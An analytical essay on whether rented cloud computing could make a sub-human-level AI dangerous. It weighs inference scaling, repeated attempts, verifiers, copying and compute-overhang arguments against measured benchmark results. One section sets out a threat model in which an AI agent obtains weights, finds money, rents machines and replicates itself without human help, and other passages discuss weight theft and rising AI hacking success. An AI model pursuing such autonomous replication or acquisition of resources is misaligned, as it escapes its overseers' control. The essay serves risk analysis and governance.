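# Whether rented cloud computing can make a weaker AI dangerous, and whether access to it can be controlled

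## The argument and what it assumes

A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it and run it on suitable computers, which many companies rent out by the hour. Some people conclude that anyone able to pay for more machines could make a model that is weaker than a human expert dangerous, without inventing anything. In some versions of the argument, the AI itself pays for the machines. The argument combines claims about technology, prices, security and law, and an analyst has to separate them before judging any of them.

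### Models, chips and rented machines

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and sellers charge by the token.

Running a model means multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. AI chips do thousands of these operations at once. Analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the standard unit.

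Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model, counted in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model on a task. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, and running the finished model takes two. According to *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024), Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, using a cluster of some 24,000 chips. By the rule of thumb, that training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to run the finished model for 45 trillion tokens. The whole argument depends on one organisation paying for training once, while everyone who later obtains the model file pays only to run it.

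Most users never have access to a model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on machines they control and sell access to the models. Customers send text and get text back, and the company can monitor the traffic or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and can't recall them once thousands of people have copied them.

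Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many smaller firms rent out AI chips over the internet. Customers can often start using them within minutes of ordering, and they stop paying when the work ends. A customer who rents a bare machine can load any model on it, including one the cloud company has never heard of.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs these claims:

1. More inference compute raises what a model can do.
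2. Copies add up, so that many of them working together achieve what one cannot.
3. The cost is within reach of the person or AI in question.
4. That person or AI can obtain both the weights and the machines.
5. Nobody is able to stop it.

Rented computing could make a weaker AI dangerous by providing more compute per task or by running more copies, and either might be enough without the other, so the argument does not need both. In either case, the actor must be able to afford the compute and get access to it, and there must be no one to intervene.

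The probability that the argument holds depends on whether it needs both routes or only one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst assigns each route a 50% chance of making some model dangerous, and each of the other three premises 80%, assuming everything before it holds. If both routes are needed, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 13%. If either route is enough and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 75%, and the total is 38%. They are probably not independent, since a task that a model can't do however long it works may well be too hard for many copies of it too. If the two routes always succeed or fail together, the total is 26%.

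Each percentage assumes that everything before it holds, and that assumption matters as much as the percentages themselves. For example, the scheme's cost depends on how much computing the gain in ability requires. If an analyst cites a test in which a model processed a billion tokens per task, but prices the threat at a million tokens per task, the cost estimate will be a thousand times too low. This mistake is easy to find because the capability and cost estimates will use different token budgets, or one of them will omit the budget.

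### Four things that "scaling up" can mean

A person with more computing power can use it to let a model reason for longer, give it more attempts, run more copies of it, or train it further. The first two are forms of inference scaling, which means raising performance by using more inference compute on each task. People often cite evidence for one of these uses in support of another.

An actor might have a budget of 100 million tokens and a task that a model completes in 1% of attempts, at 100,000 tokens an attempt. The actor could use the budget to let the model reason for much longer before it answers. There is no formula for how much this would help, so someone has to measure it on that model and that task, and the gain may stop well before the budget runs out.

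The actor could instead buy 1,000 separate attempts. If each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. But the actor must then find a correct answer among the thousand, which takes a verifier, meaning anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a test suite for software. Without one, an answer picked at random still has only a 1% chance of being right. Extra attempts also may not help if the 1% is an average over a hundred different tasks, because the model may always solve one of them and never solve the other ninety-nine. Running repeated trials of each task and measuring their success rates separately would show whether this is the case.

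Running more copies of an AI speeds up a job only to the extent that the work can be divided among them. Suppose 100 copies share the budget, and a fifth of the job consists of steps that must follow one another. However well the copies cooperate, they can finish at most 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100), or about 4.8, times as fast as one copy. It is a separate and harder question whether the group can also do something that no single copy could do in any amount of time.

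Further training changes the model's weights. By the rule of thumb above, each token costs three times as much in training as in use, so the same money pays for about 33 million tokens. Any improvement lasts and carries over to every later copy. Further training requires a copy of the weights, whereas a paying customer of a closed model can buy long reasoning and repeated attempts from the developer.

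### Three actors

A person using open weights has the easiest start, because the weights are free and renting machines is an ordinary purchase. The limits are money and the quality of the best model that a developer has chosen to publish.

Someone who steals a model's weights might get a much stronger model, but they would have to get past the developer's security and then run the model while the developer is looking for it. A state could run a stolen model in its own data centres without renting anything, so cloud companies could not stop it.

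An AI acting on its own is the hardest case to assess. It would operate as an agent, a model run in a loop with tools so that it can carry out a task with many steps. It would have to obtain a copy of some model's weights (its own or a published one), find money, rent machines and get the copy working there. Setting up working copies on other machines without human help is called autonomous replication. The argument risks being circular in this case, because the AI would have to manage all these steps before the extra computing power had improved it, with no human to supply the skills it lacks.

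Loose versions of the argument tend to merge the three actors into one that has the open-weight user's free file, the thief's access to the ability of the strongest closed model, and a machine's ability to act without a human accomplice. Such an actor may not exist. One sign of this mistake is that a report draws its evidence about ability from one model and its evidence about access from another.

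### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than today's language models. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) started from a forecast that several AI researchers had made in some form. They expected that processing power beyond that of a human brain would become cheap within a few decades and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

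Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg asked what would happen if software were the bottleneck. Sandberg explained their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the paper they had presented the day before. ("Singularity" here means a runaway growth of machine intelligence.) If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little for more copies. If software is the constraint, because progress depends on rare insights that extra researchers cannot speed up, hardware will keep improving until the insight comes. By then there will be far more computing power than one AI needs, and its makers can run many copies at once, or faster or bigger versions. A breakthrough would therefore unfold more abruptly the later it came.

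Sandberg also wrote that an AI's effective intelligence would be proportional to the fast hardware available to it, whether it ran faster, had greater intellectual power or existed in more copies. Much of the later argument depends on this claim. It assumes that more hardware brings proportional gains by all three routes, although they are quite different, and the same post reports that in many fields the link between better hardware and better AI had so far been weak.

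Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of a "hardware overhang" to a wide audience. Bostrom set out the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Recalcitrance might be low for hardware, since a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more of it. Bostrom already discussed cloud computing as a way to expand without waiting for new computers to arrive. But his argument started from software that had reached human level, and he was more confident that extra machines would let it run faster and in more copies than that they would improve the quality of its thought.

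*Superintelligence 6* (2014), the notes and comments of an online reading group on the book, records an early objection that if hardware is cheap and helpful, developers would presumably have used plenty of it already on the way to human level. One participant suggested that a more capable AI might earn or steal resources its makers never had, but conceded that this would matter only for a tiny project, not a government-funded one. The objection also applies to the rented-cloud argument. If a rich laboratory has already tested its model with very large budgets, an outsider with less money is unlikely to find big gains that the laboratory missed. The objection is much weaker if the developer spent little on testing before publishing the weights.

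Meanwhile, writers began using the term in different ways. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, applies it to a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time the software does. Without an overhang, the first such system is expensive and stays rare. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* applies the term to a situation where new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones. In *Taboo compute overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman complained that the term had no agreed meaning and asked writers to define it or drop it. His best candidate for a definition was that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs, which concerns making new models rather than running old ones. The sense relevant to rented machines is close to AI Impacts' definition: a compute overhang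 is a stock of existing computing power large enough to run a new AI system at great scale as soon as it exists.

Participants in the forum debate then identified a source of overhang that the 2010 paper had not considered. Training a large language model takes so much more hardware than running it that, by devrandom's estimate, the training cluster could afterwards run about a million copies. So even a project that spends everything it can afford ends up with spare hardware. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly argues in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that the end of training frees the hardware to run large numbers of AIs.

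Readers of devrandom's post doubted that running many copies of a model would be enough. One asked whether intelligence "stacks", so that a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 could match a model several generations later, and answered that so far they could not. He expected groups of AIs to resemble human organisations, which get far more done than one person without being much cleverer. Another pointed out that more than a million identical copies might share the same blind spots. In reply, devrandom stressed that a single improvement to the weights could be applied to every copy, which no human organisation can do with its staff. The thread dates from 2024 and discusses models that are long out of date, and nobody in it had a measurement that settled the matter.

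In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in 2023, Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of early 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. He treated the brain's computation as an upper limit on what such an AI would need, and judged 10¹⁴ operations per second to be more than enough to match it. If he is right, controlling data centres would achieve little, because no one would need to rent one. But his estimate assumes that somebody has already invented much better algorithms and spent years refining them. It is of little use for judging a model that exists today, whose size already fixes the hardware it needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems able to automate AI research might speed up progress through better software even if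 the amount of hardware stayed the same.

Most of this literature is about an AI at or above human level that is controlled by the people who built it. The rented-cloud argument is about a model below human level that is used by an outsider. The model's lower ability especially weakens the case that running many copies is useful. Many copies are clearly useful when a single copy can do the job, but a million copies of a model that can't do it may be useless.

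### "Weaker than human" at what?

Bostrom drew human ability as a single horizontal line that machines would one day cross. The abilities of late-2026 models are too uneven to be measured against a single line.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it.

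According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reports a lower score for office work, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. The model took roughly 40 minutes a task on that test.

Part of the explanation may be that software such as Lean can check a mathematical proof, while much office work has no such check. No program can certify, for example, that a summary of a long document includes the right points. If this is right, extra computing power will improve some abilities of a "weak" model far more than others, and the improved abilities could include harmful ones.

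The phrase "below human level" also doesn't specify which human is meant. Byrnes used "human level" to mean the ability to invent science and technology as well as John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century. He compared his estimate of the computing power required with those of forecasters who had been asked about a much lower bar, yet their median was still about 3,000 times his. Because estimates of what "human level" requires differ this much, calling a model "below human level" tells an analyst very little.

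A usable claim about what a model can do specifies a task, a standard of success and a budget. For example, it might say that a model with 100 million tokens and a given set of tools completes a particular task in at least half of its attempts. This describes the model's effective capability, which is what it achieves with a stated budget of inference compute, tools and copies rather than in one quick answer.

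### The questions in order

For a given model, the analyst has to ask:

1. Which task would make the model dangerous, in whose hands, and how well would it have to perform?
2. How far does one copy's performance on that task rise with more inference compute, and where does it level off?
3. Do many copies achieve more than one copy with the same total budget?
4. What does that much computing cost on rented machines, and can this actor pay?
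5. When will the actor have the weights of a model this good?
6. If the actor is the AI itself, can it get working copies running on other machines without human help?
7. Can it also find the money to keep them running?
8. What would a cloud provider notice, and what could it refuse?
9. Whom does the law oblige to check or to act, and which routes does it leave open?

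## How much more one model can do with more computing power

Extra inference compute helps a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models far larger token budgets than usual on seven benchmarks. Scores in mathematics and hacking kept rising well beyond the usual limits, while scores on a medical test barely moved (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). No single multiplier can therefore describe how much a model gains from more compute. An analyst has to measure the gain on the task in question, or on one very like it, and know how the model used the extra tokens.

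### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and guided search

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes out its working can therefore use the result of one step in the next, and can notice a mistake and go back. At a fixed cost per token, 10,000 tokens of working cost a hundred times as much as a direct answer of 100 tokens. An agent can also act between steps, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying a fix. Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so McFadyen and colleagues had each model replace older parts of its record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens.

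Each repeated attempt starts from scratch. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a second attempt can take a different route. A person or a program then checks the results and keeps a correct one. Starting over frees the model from a bad early decision, but the model can't learn from its earlier failures as it can in a long run.

Guided search mixes the two. In outline:

1. The model proposes several possible next steps.
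2. It estimates how promising each one looks.
3. A search program picks the most promising and asks the model for the steps that could follow.
4. Whatever turns up further along changes the estimates for the earlier steps, and the program drops the weak branches.
5. When the budget runs out, the program takes the step with the best record.

Go-playing programs search over possible moves, calling their neural network thousands of times before making one. Language models can search over lines of reasoning instead. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, compares several such methods and describes one case where accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning steps examined. The weak point is judging partial solutions, because a model that can't recognise a promising one will use its computing power on the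 wrong branches.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task in 1% of attempts, the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the chance of at least one success is 63%. Three hundred attempts raise that chance to 95%. In general, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so a task the model solves once in 10,000 tries needs about 30,000.

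The formula fails when applied to an average over tasks of very different difficulty. For example, a model might solve 40 of a test's 100 tasks half the time, 30 of them 1% of the time, and the other 30 never. Its average success rate on the first attempt would be 20.3%.

| Attempts per task | One task with p = 1% | The mixed test | What the formula gives if p = 20.3% on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
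| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 43% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 70% | over 99.9% |

The score on the mixed test can never exceed 70%, however large the budget. Real results flatten in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt in SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Within four attempts, it had solved 68.7%. If it had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt, more than the older model solved in four.

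It is much harder to show that p is zero than that it is small. If n attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n (at the usual 95% confidence, for large n). McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times per condition, a large and costly experiment, yet five straight failures rule out only success rates above 45%. An actor who can pay for 10,000 attempts would expect about 10 successes if p is 0.1%, but none if p is zero. A test with five attempts per task can't detect that difference.

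### Picking out the right answer

Extra attempts help little without a verifier to pick out the right ones, so researchers use two measures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and *n@k* is the chance that a right one is among n answers selected from the k. When Epoch AI reanalysed results from AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, pass@k kept rising with more attempts, but 10@k levelled off because the filter did not reliably select the best answers.

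An imperfect verifier limits the gain in a way that more attempts can't repair. If the verifier accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

With p = 1% and f = 2%, that share is 34%. A thousand attempts yield about ten right answers and twenty wrong ones that pass the check, and a million attempts yield the same ratio. Voting among the answers doesn't help either, unless the right answer is the most common one. If 1% of attempts give the right answer and 5% share the same mistake, adding votes makes the mistake more certain to win.

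McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of a verifier by letting models resubmit answers, with and without being told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on FrontierMath or on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, perhaps because models could already check their work on both by running code.

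Even the 9.3 points are generous, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on the medical test, where models had often reached a good answer and then made it worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same weakness across ten leading models, which produced right answers in parallel attempts but could not reliably choose them.

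Success is checkable in some harmful tasks. An intruder, for example, knows whether a break-in worked. But a real target may notice failed attempts and respond, whereas benchmarks let a model fail any number of times. And someone who asks a model for a laboratory procedure may be unable to check the answer without carrying it out.

### How much training extra inference can replace

Villalobos and Atkinson tried to estimate how much more inference compute a model would need to perform as well as one trained with more compute. They looked at five techniques and gave estimates for three kinds of task.

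| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Reasoning in sequence, or work that splits into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Answers that are cheap to check, with many attempts allowed | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had low confidence in the last and largest trade, which they had seen only in programming and formal proofs. They estimated it by extending a curve over twice the range of its data, and the gains had stopped on an easier set of mathematics problems.

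Some of the evidence comes from the board game Hex, which Andy Jones trained programs of different sizes to play in 2021. Epoch AI repeated and extended the experiment. Among weak players, about 40 times more search made up for ten times less training. Search replaced training more efficiently near perfect play, where 13 times more search made up for 40 times less training. At perfect play, neither could improve the results further. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so these rates may not apply to tasks that have neither.

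The example most often used to support the rented-cloud argument comes from the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. He suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference compute and perform at the level of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which would undercut laws that single out models by their training compute. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), has the rule of thumb behind it:

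effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 10,000 times more inference counts as using about 630 times more training, so the model would perform as if its developer had used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train it, a little short of Ord's round figure. The estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson are less favourable. Only the bottom row of their table shows a thousandfold saving in training, and it requires about 100,000 times more inference and answers that are easy to check.

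Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the rate with public test results. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using 111,300 tokens. Models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude (25 times), but the two token counts differ by only 1.2 orders (14 times). If the same ratio held at each step across a thousandfold gap in training compute, the models with less training would need about 16,000 times more inference by the first figure and 3,000 times more by the second. Ord's figure of 10,000 falls between them.

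So the rate in Ord's example is reasonable, but it is doubtful whether the trade can go on that far. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every half-year of releases he examined. Nobody has shown a model making up a thousandfold gap on a broad range of tasks. Ord himself reports that current methods often hit plateaus that no amount of additional compute will overcome. He says that getting past them takes substantial research and engineering, which renting more machines does not provide.

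Ord took OpenAI's o3 model as a sign that developers were delaying the plateaus. In December 2024, o3 scored between 76% and 88% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, using up to 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. The smaller o1 models scored between 8% and 13%. This was an important result at the time, but it compares different models, so it doesn't show that o1-mini would have reached 88% with 10,000 times its usual budget, which is the claim the rented-cloud argument depends on.

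There is also some evidence that weaker models gain less from extra tokens on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test by the difficulty index he used, the smaller model gained more. This evidence is weak because it covers only two models at two effort settings each, but it fits the general pattern that newer and better models make more use of a large budget.

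### What larger budgets bought in 2026

The most useful measurements come from AISI, where McFadyen and colleagues used the same methods on very different tasks. They raised token budgets, summarised long records and allowed resubmission. They deliberately chose simple, general methods, so a skilled operator could probably get larger gains. The table shows the average gain between the usual budget and the largest one they tried on the five benchmarks in their main experiment. To make the rows comparable, the last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

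| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
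| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks flat in the fourth column only because its usual budget was already close to the new limit. It gained almost as much per tenfold increase as FrontierMath, although this rate is very rough because it comes from such a small increase. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software tests, but it starts from 1 million tokens. The two figures can both be right, but either one alone gives the wrong idea of how much compute matters.

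The gains also vary widely between models. The average FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points has a spread of 11 points either way, and the two oldest models levelled off before the newer ones did.

Hacking tests showed the steadiest gains. In March 2026 AISI and the security firm Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which tested models on small, self-contained hacking problems with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the problems only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have wrongly suggested that they couldn't solve them. A companion study, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found the same pattern, with no plateau, on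 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI also expressed the gain as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its hacking problems, raising the token budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the horizon about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14.

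These are substantial gains, and they came from methods that anyone with the weights could copy. They support the first premise of the rented-cloud argument for hacking better than for any other harmful task that researchers have publicly measured. But a stronger model often makes more difference than a bigger budget. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that its designers had secured and left without a deliberate way in. The models' safeguards were switched off. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Someone limited to the older model could have succeeded only if it had a small success rate that the test was too short to reveal, since even twelve straight failures are compatible with a rate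 of up to 22%.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested one of the strongest models on challenges built from real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and solved none in the hardest grade. But it did find and exploit several previously unknown flaws in widely used software, so failing most of a test like this doesn't prove that a model is harmless.

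There are far fewer measurements outside code, mathematics and hacking. *Proof of Time* (2026) tested whether agents could judge scientific ideas from evidence that predated the outcome, and allowed them 15, 30 or 50 messages. Most models did much better with more messages. Claude models gained the most, and GPT models levelled off earlier. The agents could not check their final judgments, so the extra messages presumably helped by letting them find and read more evidence. HealthBench gave models no tools and nothing further to look up, so its results alone do not show that compute is useless wherever answers are hard to check.

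### Training the gains back into the model

Long reasoning uses extra computing power on every task. A developer can make part of the gain permanent by training the model to give directly the answers it previously reached by a long search. Researchers call the search *amplification* and the training *distillation*. The new model can then search from a better starting point, and the developer can repeat the cycle.

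DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the clearest success. It began in 2017 with an untrained network. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, each using search to look ahead before moving. DeepMind then trained the network to predict each game's winner and the moves the search had chosen, and started the next round. After 40 days and 29 million games, or by Ord's count about 1,160 rounds, the program was rated 5,185. The earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, and the best humans were in the low 3,000s.

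Without any search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, which is professional strength. It had learned much, but far from all, of what the search found. The same network with search was rated 2,130 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, the network alone would be expected to win about one in 200,000 games against it.

Go suits this method unusually well because the rules determine who won, so every game provides a correct training signal. For language models, the nearest equivalents are mathematics and programming, where a developer can generate many solutions, test them and train on those that pass. If a model solves a kind of problem 1% of the time, 100,000 attempts produce about 1,000 correct solutions to train on, though they produce none if the model never solves that kind of problem.

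Language models have probably gone through part of this cycle. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI trained o3 partly on the output of o1, which would amount to one round. But in October 2025 he wrote that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the full cycle successfully on language models, and he thought it might stall quickly or need larger models at each step. In August 2026 Ruiloba Portilla found the preconditions in place, because developers were training smaller models on more text, and such models need less computing power to produce long reasoning in bulk. He could not tell from public data whether any laboratory was running the cycle.

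An analyst should therefore assume that a capable team with the weights, a verifier and the skill to train a model can manage one round of improvement. Many successive rounds, like AlphaGo Zero's, remain unproven for language models. If a developer achieves them, they will affect outsiders mainly through the next set of weights it publishes or loses to theft or a leak.

### Whether hard problems outgrow any budget

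Some critics argue that more computing power can never achieve much, because the difficulty of interesting problems rises steeply. The writer Ramez Naam, making this case against the idea of runaway machine intelligence, pointed out that computational chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find their problems hard.

The arithmetic behind the objection is correct. How much larger a problem extra compute can handle depends on how fast the work grows with the problem's size. If the work doubles with each extra element, a million times more compute adds only 20 elements, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A computer that could handle 50 elements could then handle 70. If the work grows with the square of the size, the same increase allows a problem a thousand times as large.

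*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, breaks the objection into premises and disputes most of them. The theorems about steep growth usually concern the exact best answer in the worst case, and people rarely need either. For example, finding the shortest route through a list of cities becomes intractable in theory as the list grows, but programs have found the provably shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

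Gwern also argues that slightly better performance can have large consequences. A chess program rated 476 points above the world champion would win about 94% of single games, but over 99% of five-game matches. An attacker can also switch to an easier problem. Breaking a good cipher by trying every key is hopeless on any budget, so intelligence agencies look for faulty software or steal the key instead.

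This is a good answer to the claim that complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible, but it gives much less support to the claim that more compute will make a particular weak model dangerous. Someone has to find the approximation or think of stealing the key, and a weak model may do neither. AISI's hacking results also show a mild version of what the critics describe, since each equal gain in success required doubling the budget.

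AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking problems. It reports that tokens rise roughly in proportion to human time, but its own example rises faster, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, which is closer to the square of the time. Either way, the growth is far slower than in problems where the computation doubles with each extra element. However, the data include only tasks that some agent solved, so we can't tell from them how many tokens the unsolved tasks would take, or whether any number would be enough.

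### Making an estimate and spotting a bad one

To estimate the gain for a given model, an analyst should run it on the task at several budgets spread over at least a hundredfold range, with repeated attempts at each task and separate records for each. The result is a curve. McFadyen and colleagues use a simple test for whether the curve has levelled off at the largest budget:

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

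They treat growth of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. If a model scores 28% with 15 million tokens and 29% with 30 million, the growth is 1 / 0.301, or 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The curve is still rising, so the model's limit is unknown, and the analyst should state this in the estimate. If the curve is flat, the analyst still has to rule out a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long records, because any of these can flatten the curve before the model reaches its own limit.

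Bad estimates of what a model can do often rest on a single token budget, and a score reported without a token count is a sign of this. AISI properly stated the budget when it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. It added that the 2.5 million limit understates what the best models can do. The choice of budget also affects how fast the field appears to be moving. For models released over the year before AISI's summary, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

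Charts of these results are also easy to misread, because the budget axis usually runs 1, 10, 100 rather than 1, 2, 3. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain requires multiplying the budget by the same factor. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubled about 4.6 times for a gain of 25 points, or 5.4 points per doubling, so 100 million tokens should give about 35%. A reader who assumes that equal increases in compute bring equal gains would predict 56%. If the line continues that far, reaching 55% would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

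The choice of tasks can bias an estimate even when every measurement is sound. Researchers prefer tests that a program can mark, and extra attempts and self-checking tend to work best on those tasks. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that his data lean towards science and other checkable subjects. An estimate based only on code, mathematics and hacking supports conclusions about those fields, but forecasts about fraud or laboratory work need their own measurements. Similarly, if more computing power doesn't improve results on a medical test, it may still improve them in hacking.

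## Whether many copies achieve more than one

A thousand copies of a model can do about a thousand times as much of whatever one copy already does well, and for some harms that is enough. In fraud, each victim is a separate job, so a model that is only mediocre at deceiving people can do great harm by working on a thousand of them at once. It is harder to establish whether many copies can do something that no single copy could. Those who argue for this often have evidence only that a group gets more done.

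Epoch AI's economic argument for copying treats output as proportional to I × Tᶜ, where I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c measures how well extra training substitutes for extra inference and is probably around 1. A developer who doubles both kinds of compute gets about four times the output, from twice as many copies that are each twice as efficient. Someone who has only downloaded or stolen the weights can't change T, so twice the machines give at most twice the output. "Output" here means an amount of work of a given quality, such as lines of code, so the formula does not imply that a group can write code that no single copy could. Epoch AI also lists the assumption that twice the machines give twice the output among the unrealistic ones in its simple model of an economy run by AI.

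### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra copies can do for the speed of a job. If a share s of the job consists of steps that must follow one another, and n copies split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of a job can't be split among copies, 1,000 copies finish it about 9.9 times as fast as one copy (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000)), and no number of copies can finish it ten times as fast.

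| Share that can't be split | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

In the middle row, going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds only 8% to the speed. It can also waste a lot of money. A job that takes one copy 1,000 hours would take 1,000 copies about 101 hours, so renting machines for all of them throughout would mean paying for about 101,000 copy-hours to get 1,000 hours of work. Releasing the idle machines avoids most of the waste.

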